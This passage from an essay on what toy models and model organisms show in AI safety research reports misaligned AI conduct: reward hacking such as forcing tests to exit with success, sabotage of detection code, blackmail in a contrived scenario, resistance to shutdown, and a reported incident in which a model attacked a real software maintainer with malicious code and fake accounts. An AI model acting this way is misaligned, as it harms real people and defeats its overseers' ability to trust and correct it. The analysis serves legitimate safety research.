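The question about irrelevant details is the hardest. At least one detail matters, since Redwood found that the abrupt changes happen in quite different places when other functions replace the ReLU. But Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, proved that the neat shapes are unnecessary. They use colours to illustrate the problem. If red, green and blue point in three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, equal amounts of all three cancel out. Dark red, which is one third red, therefore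 lands on the same point as salmon, which is full red with two thirds each of green and blue. If no more than two of the colours can be present at once, each point stands for only one mixture.

They then proved that the toy's formula can identify exactly which features are active for several kinds of *W*, as long as few enough are active at once. Even a random matrix almost always works. With *d* dimensions and *n* features, the number of active features the formula can handle grows like √(*d*/log *n*), so adding many more features lowers it only slightly. The proof covers every combination of that many features, so it holds regardless of which features tend to occur together.

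This is the kind of demonstration that Batterman and Rice ask for. It shows that many matrices would work, but it doesn't show that training leads very different networks to one of them. Ivanitskiy and colleagues also simplify the task by making each feature either present or absent, so the network only has to detect which features are present.

### Replacing the made-up features with words

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks. They were much less certain about the geometry and the way features move during training. One way to test these expectations is to remove some of the toy model's simplifications.

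Not every simple model of a neural network allows this. Páez's *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* discusses rule lists and decision trees that imitate a complicated model so that ordinary users can understand it. One checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial uses only their age and whether they have previously failed to appear in court. It did as well as complicated models trained on 64 features. Páez argues that if we added detail to such a surrogate until it matched its target, it would become as hard to understand as the target. Different surrogates can also do equally well, so we can't assume that any one of them contains exactly the factors that make a difference.

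He sets aside models of how a type of network works in general, which include the superposition toy model. That model doesn't imitate any particular network, so researchers can change one assumption and still have a model simple enough to study.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, dropped the assumption that features are independent. They kept the small ReLU network, but their features were the 10,000 most common words in a large collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words like "the". Each input records which of these words appear in a stretch of text. A passage that contains "December" is more likely than most to contain "Christmas", so the features are correlated.

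Superposition still occurred after the change, but interference was often useful. In the original toy model, interference is an error that the network has to keep small or filter out. Here "December" raises the output for "Christmas", which is often correct. The benefit is even clearer for "Beatles", which the network hardly restores when it is the only word in the input but restores much better when related words are present. Context helped in 81% of the test passages that contained "Beatles". When a similar passage doesn't contain the word, the ReLU and a negative bias keep the network from wrongly outputting it.

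The geometry also changed, with words of related meaning clustering together and the months forming a circle, because January appears more often with February and December than with August. Researchers had already found such clusters and circles in real language models, and the usual account of superposition did not explain them. The clusters were distinct when the network had 200 dimensions and weaker when it had 800. They returned when Prieto and colleagues used weight decay, a common training method that penalizes large weights. Overlapping directions for related words need less total weight than a separate full-length direction for each word.

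Elhage and colleagues had partly anticipated this in a few experiments with features that occur together. Their networks kept such features at right angles where possible, and placed them close together when there wasn't enough room. Their forecast held up. Superposition persisted when features were no longer independent but the neat shapes mostly did not, so the assumption of independence evidently mattered only for the shapes. But Prieto and colleagues also used a toy network, which they call "intentionally simple", so the forecast has been tested on more realistic data but not yet on a more realistic network.

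A circle in a language model may also have a different cause. Prieto and colleagues trained another network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It also formed a circle, although no numbers appeared together more often than others, and it used positions on the circle to calculate the answer.

### Evidence from language models

Encouraged by the toy model, researchers built *sparse autoencoders*, which are meant to undo superposition by looking for more directions than a network has dimensions. Prieto and colleagues note that researchers have used these to find interpretable features even in leading language models. This is probably the best evidence that superposition occurs in those models, but it doesn't show how many features a model has, because researchers choose in advance how many directions to look for.

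Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, compared a toy with a language model more directly, though the language model had only one layer. If features overlap, some of the apparent connections between them should be useless by-products of the overlap. In the toy, they could tell which connections were useful by removing each one and measuring the error. They trained two toys from different random starting points and found that only the useful connections matched. Earlier work had found a similar pattern in a pair of one-layer language models.

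The match is encouraging, but the researchers adjusted the toy model to get it. They stopped training early because this made the toy model look more like the language model, and they needed a second, more elaborate toy model to reproduce cases where useful and useless connections are equally strong. They describe the work as very preliminary.

They also noticed that the clean shapes disappear when each feature is active only one time in a thousand, although the overlap between features stays below a limit. Many features of language models may be much rarer than that. Elhage and colleagues guess that some of their names make up fewer than one in a million of the words in a language model's training data, yet language models store information about those people. One of Ivanitskiy and colleagues' proofs depends largely on small overlaps, so superposition could work well without the shapes.

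*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) studied a larger language model, Llama 2-7b, using the names of 29,503 songs, films and books. Modell found that the model represents their release dates as positions along a curve that bends through several dimensions. By moving the model's internal state along this curve, he could influence which year it gave as a release date. The model therefore uses the curve, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between two graphs. But Modell assumes that representations of different things add together, and doesn't test whether there are more features than dimensions. The curve is also more complicated than the representations in the original toy model, where each feature has a single direction.

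Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (*Spectral Superposition*, 2026) think that such shapes can be as important as the features themselves. If they are right, even a complete list of features would leave out some of what a network represents. Features might share dimensions just because they rarely come up together, as with marine biology and abstract algebra. The days of the week might instead share dimensions because their order is worth representing, and a method that returns seven separate directions would lose that order. Ivanov and colleagues developed a mathematical description of how whole groups of features share dimensions, and used it to classify all the shapes in the original toy model. It can be applied to any weight matrix, so it may help researchers look for similar groups in real networks.

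### Whether small results have to carry over

A common criticism of research on small networks is that the results may not hold in large ones. Liu's *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* raises a more worrying possibility, that a small network and a large one show the same behaviour for entirely different reasons. Liu recommends building a path between the toy model and the real one by changing the network or the data a little at a time. If the behaviour changes along the way, researchers can see what changed it.

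Liu gives an example from a project he supervised. An image generator behaved strangely when trained on a standard set of photographs, and a student saw the same behaviour in a tiny network trained on made-up points. Nobody could tell whether the cause was the same. Liu advised keeping the large network and cutting the photographs down to ten. Prieto and colleagues instead used a tiny network with realistic data. A useful next step would be to train a large network on data with known features and check whether it stores them in the same way.

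The main result of Elhage and colleagues is that networks can represent features in superposition. That possibility is enough to undermine one kind of safety argument. Someone who inspects every neuron in a language model and finds nothing dangerous can't conclude that the model represents nothing dangerous, unless they can rule out superposition. It is much harder to argue that a model is safe because researchers have listed all its features. They would need to know how many features that model has and how those features overlap, and they can't learn either from a toy model.

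## What small artificial alignment experiments establish

Elhage and colleagues wanted to make AI systems safer by finding out what networks represent. Other safety researchers study how these systems behave, for example whether a system would let people switch it off, or whether it would pursue the goal its developers trained it for. Some of their setups are as simple as Schelling's grid, while others put full-sized language models in artificial situations.

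### A robot with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a human and a robot. The robot's only aim is to get the human the best result, but it doesn't know whether the action it is considering would help or harm the human. It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait while the human decides whether to press the switch.

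The game addresses an argument that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist shutdown. Stuart Russell, one of the game's designers, summarized the argument as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", meaning that a machine can't achieve its goal once it has been switched off.

Suppose the action is worth either +3 or −1 to the human, with equal chance, and the human knows which. Acting immediately is worth 1 on average. Waiting is worth (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5, because a rational human allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the robot should leave the switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

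If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth ½ × 3(1 − *e*) − ½ × *e* = 1.5 − 2*e*, which is more than 1 only if *e* is below 0.25. This limit depends on the robot's confidence. If the robot assigns probability *q* to the action being good, and *q* is at least ¼, waiting is best only when *e* is below (1 − *q*)/(1 + 2*q*).

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Error rate above which the robot should act |
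|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 | 25% |
| 70% | 1.8 | 2.1 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.6% |
| 99% | 2.96 | 2.97 | 0.3% |

Strevens's defence of idealization doesn't justify assuming a faultless human, because human error changes the answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point with the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

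The value of waiting also depends on which mistakes the human makes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a human who errs less often when more is at stake, and who allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)). A larger β makes the choices more random. If β is 2, this human wrongly blocks the +3 action 18% of the time and wrongly allows the −1 action 38% of the time. The average error rate is 28%, above the 25% limit, but waiting is still worth about 1.04 because the more serious mistake is rarer.

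*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) de-idealizes the model further by allowing the robot any beliefs and the human any pattern of errors. It proves that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. Other simplifications remain, such as the original game's assumption that the robot can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

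The game is a counterexample to the claim that any capable agent with a goal *must* resist shutdown. Reutlinger and colleagues describe this modal use of toy models, although they don't discuss the game. By their definition, it is probably an autonomous toy model, since decision theory describes how a rational agent should act and is not a confirmed theory of how trained networks behave. To apply the result to a deployed system, we would need evidence that the system aims at whatever its users want, is uncertain about what that is, and treats an attempt to switch it off as information. Developers can't write these properties directly into a language model, because its behaviour comes from training.

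### The agent that ran past the coin

Training can also produce a different goal from the one the designers intended. People had discussed this possibility online since at least 2016, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations.

Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained a neural network on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with a reward of 10 for the coin and nothing for anything else. In these levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved it to random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

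This showed that an agent can stay competent in new surroundings without pursuing the goal its designers rewarded. The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, so a correct reward isn't enough to prevent this.

The agent might have learned either to move right or to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time. But the part of the network that predicts future reward gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

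Calling either of these a "goal" needs some justification. Langosco and colleagues propose comparing how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following fixed rules. On a small grid, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the wrong square was pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered at random. The calculation is impractical for anything as complicated as CoinRun, where they had to judge from behaviour.

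The result depends heavily on the idealization that the coin is always at the end of the level in training. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that scattering the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough to train agents that could find coins anywhere.

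Other tasks need more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, always putting the cheese in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go there. They then placed the cheese within larger and larger regions around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So we can't infer from the 2% figure how much variety a language model needs. We would have to know which goals its training fails to distinguish, and which of those it would learn most easily.

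### A specimen is not a theoretical model

AI safety researchers can get closer to deployed systems by experimenting on language models themselves. They use the term *model organism* for an AI system that they train to show a fault so that they can study it. They borrowed the term from biology, where it refers to species such as the fruit fly.

Levy and Currie, in *Model organisms are not (theoretical) models* (2015), argue that scientists learn from fruit flies and from equations in different ways. A theoretical model depends on explicit, known analogies, such as Schelling's decision that his tokens would stand for residents. Biologists treat a fly as a specimen of a wider group rather than deciding what its genes stand for. They extrapolate from the fly to the group, often because the group's members share ancestors.

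Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) distinguish a model organism's representational *target*, the phenomenon researchers use it to study, from its representational *scope*, the range of other organisms to which the results apply. A study of fruit flies might have heredity as its target and all animals as its scope. *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* (Sartori 2023) argues against Levy and Currie that model organisms do represent. Sartori thinks we can justify an inference from mice to people if we have a suitable key, like those Nguyen describes for toy models.

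These philosophers write about biology, but we can infer from their work that a language model with an implanted fault is also a specimen. It resembles other language models because they have similar architectures, data and training methods, whereas organisms resemble each other because they share ancestors. This resemblance makes extrapolation easier to defend than it is for the off-switch game. But because the fault is artificial, researchers can't use the model to learn how often such faults arise on their own. Similarly, they can use a mouse with an induced tumour to study what tumours do and which drugs shrink them, but not to learn how often mice get tumours.

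### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues described the best-known example of such a fault in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, and some said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o almost never gave misaligned answers.

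Two comparisons help identify the cause of the misalignment. Models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user in the examples had asked for it for a computer security class. So the flawed code was not enough by itself, and it seems to matter that the assistant in the original examples was harming someone who trusted it.

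Turner and colleagues later produced the effect in much smaller models by training them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. The effect therefore doesn't depend on code or on GPT-4o.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards. Misalignment varies across questions, and the original model evidently has some influence on where it appears.

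These variations support the claim that the choice of data and model is largely irrelevant to whether the effect occurs. They are not the kind of demonstration Batterman and Rice want, because nobody has derived the effect or shown which models must have it.

### From bad examples to flawed rewards

No developer would deliberately train a product on sabotaged code, but developers sometimes train models on tasks with flawed grading. A model can then learn *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task. For example, it can make a test program exit early and report success.

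Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the consequences of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing reward hacks, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to them. At the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also became more misaligned on tests of other behaviour, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

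This is good evidence that Betley and colleagues' result can carry over, because the narrow misbehaviour came from the model's attempts to earn reward, not from examples researchers had written. The comparison with the security class also had a counterpart. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the misalignment mostly didn't spread.

The experiment was still partly artificial, because MacDiarmid and colleagues supplied the documents and picked the vulnerable tasks. It shows what can happen when a model learns to cheat in realistic training, but not how often ordinary training leads to the same result.

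### Contrived scenarios and missing controls

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that AI safety researchers often overlook this difference. They compare research on *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues misaligned goals, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Washoe, a chimpanzee, signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and stories like this convinced many people that apes could form new phrases. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded his sessions with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the animal.

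Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI researchers also prompt the behaviour they report. In one well-known test, a language model playing a company's assistant learned that an employee was having an affair and blackmailed him. The scenario put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways of reaching its goal, so the result is weak evidence of how common blackmail would be in ordinary use.

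Summerfield and colleagues also want better controls. Some researchers report that models resist shutdown when told both to finish a task and to shut down. Summerfield and colleagues suggest an innocuous comparison, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also told that another is better. If its responses are just as inconsistent, the shutdown experiment may show only that models handle conflicting instructions badly.

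One reply is that a single example is enough when the worst case would be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues answer that without replication, we can't distinguish a tendency from a random slip, just as we can't tell from one wrong line call whether a tennis player is cheating or made a mistake. They are right about tendencies, but one clear case refutes the claim that models never blackmail people, however contrived the scenario.

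Emergent misalignment stands up to these criticisms fairly well. The questions put no pressure on the model, the experiment has controls, and Summerfield and colleagues themselves praise it for carefully testing when the behaviour generalizes. But the 20% figure comes from selected questions, so it isn't an estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in everyday use.

### The traces that narrow training leaves

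Researchers also use model organisms to practise finding hidden faults. This works only if implanted faults are about as hard to find as natural ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that implanted faults can be much easier to find.

Researchers studied 33 model organisms, including six with emergent misalignment. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original version on the first few words of unrelated web text, and averaged the difference between the two models' internal activations. They then amplified this difference and added it back into the fine-tuned model as it generated text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on nothing but number sequences. With the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with something about coffee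 for cat lovers.

An AI agent with access to these differences identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the organisms. The best agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with ten times as many questions. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw language model into a chatbot left little or no trace. So a method that finds the fault in a model organism may fail on a deployed model whose fault developed during broad training.

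Minder and colleagues think the traces come from overfitting, since all the fine-tuning examples share a subject and the model learns to represent it constantly. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made the traces too weak for their agents to use reliably. In some models it also weakened the implanted belief the researchers wanted to study. The objection therefore applies mostly to particular ways of making model organisms. It casts doubt on tests of detection methods much more than on the finding that narrow training can have broad effects.

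### Models that recognize a test

A language model, unlike a fruit fly, may work out that it is in an experiment. An incident in July 2026 made this a practical concern. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

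In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. They took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. The model then continued, while a simulator with no internet access generated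 fictional results for its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether the attack would harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three runs out of 25. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people.

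The original attack is therefore hard to excuse as a reasonable mistake about what was real. Järviniemi and colleagues also found that the model's reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For instance, it inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too.

The replay also has idealizations, since a model might notice that the results are invented. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognized the simulation too often. Only months earlier, in April, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) had reported that models could not reliably distinguish the institute's tests from real use.

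Recognizing a test can distort the results in either direction. A model may misbehave because it thinks no real people are involved, or behave well because it thinks researchers are judging it. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in the replay, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected a test of its alignment. They recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model says its surroundings are simulated. The incident supports this advice, because Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated and attacked them.

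The incident also reduces what Sullivan calls link uncertainty, by showing that a leading model can do outside a simulation what researchers had mostly seen inside one. The gap between Mythos 5's statements and its actions also resembles a result from the reward-hacking study, in which safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned on longer tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may likewise have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they would need details of that training to check.
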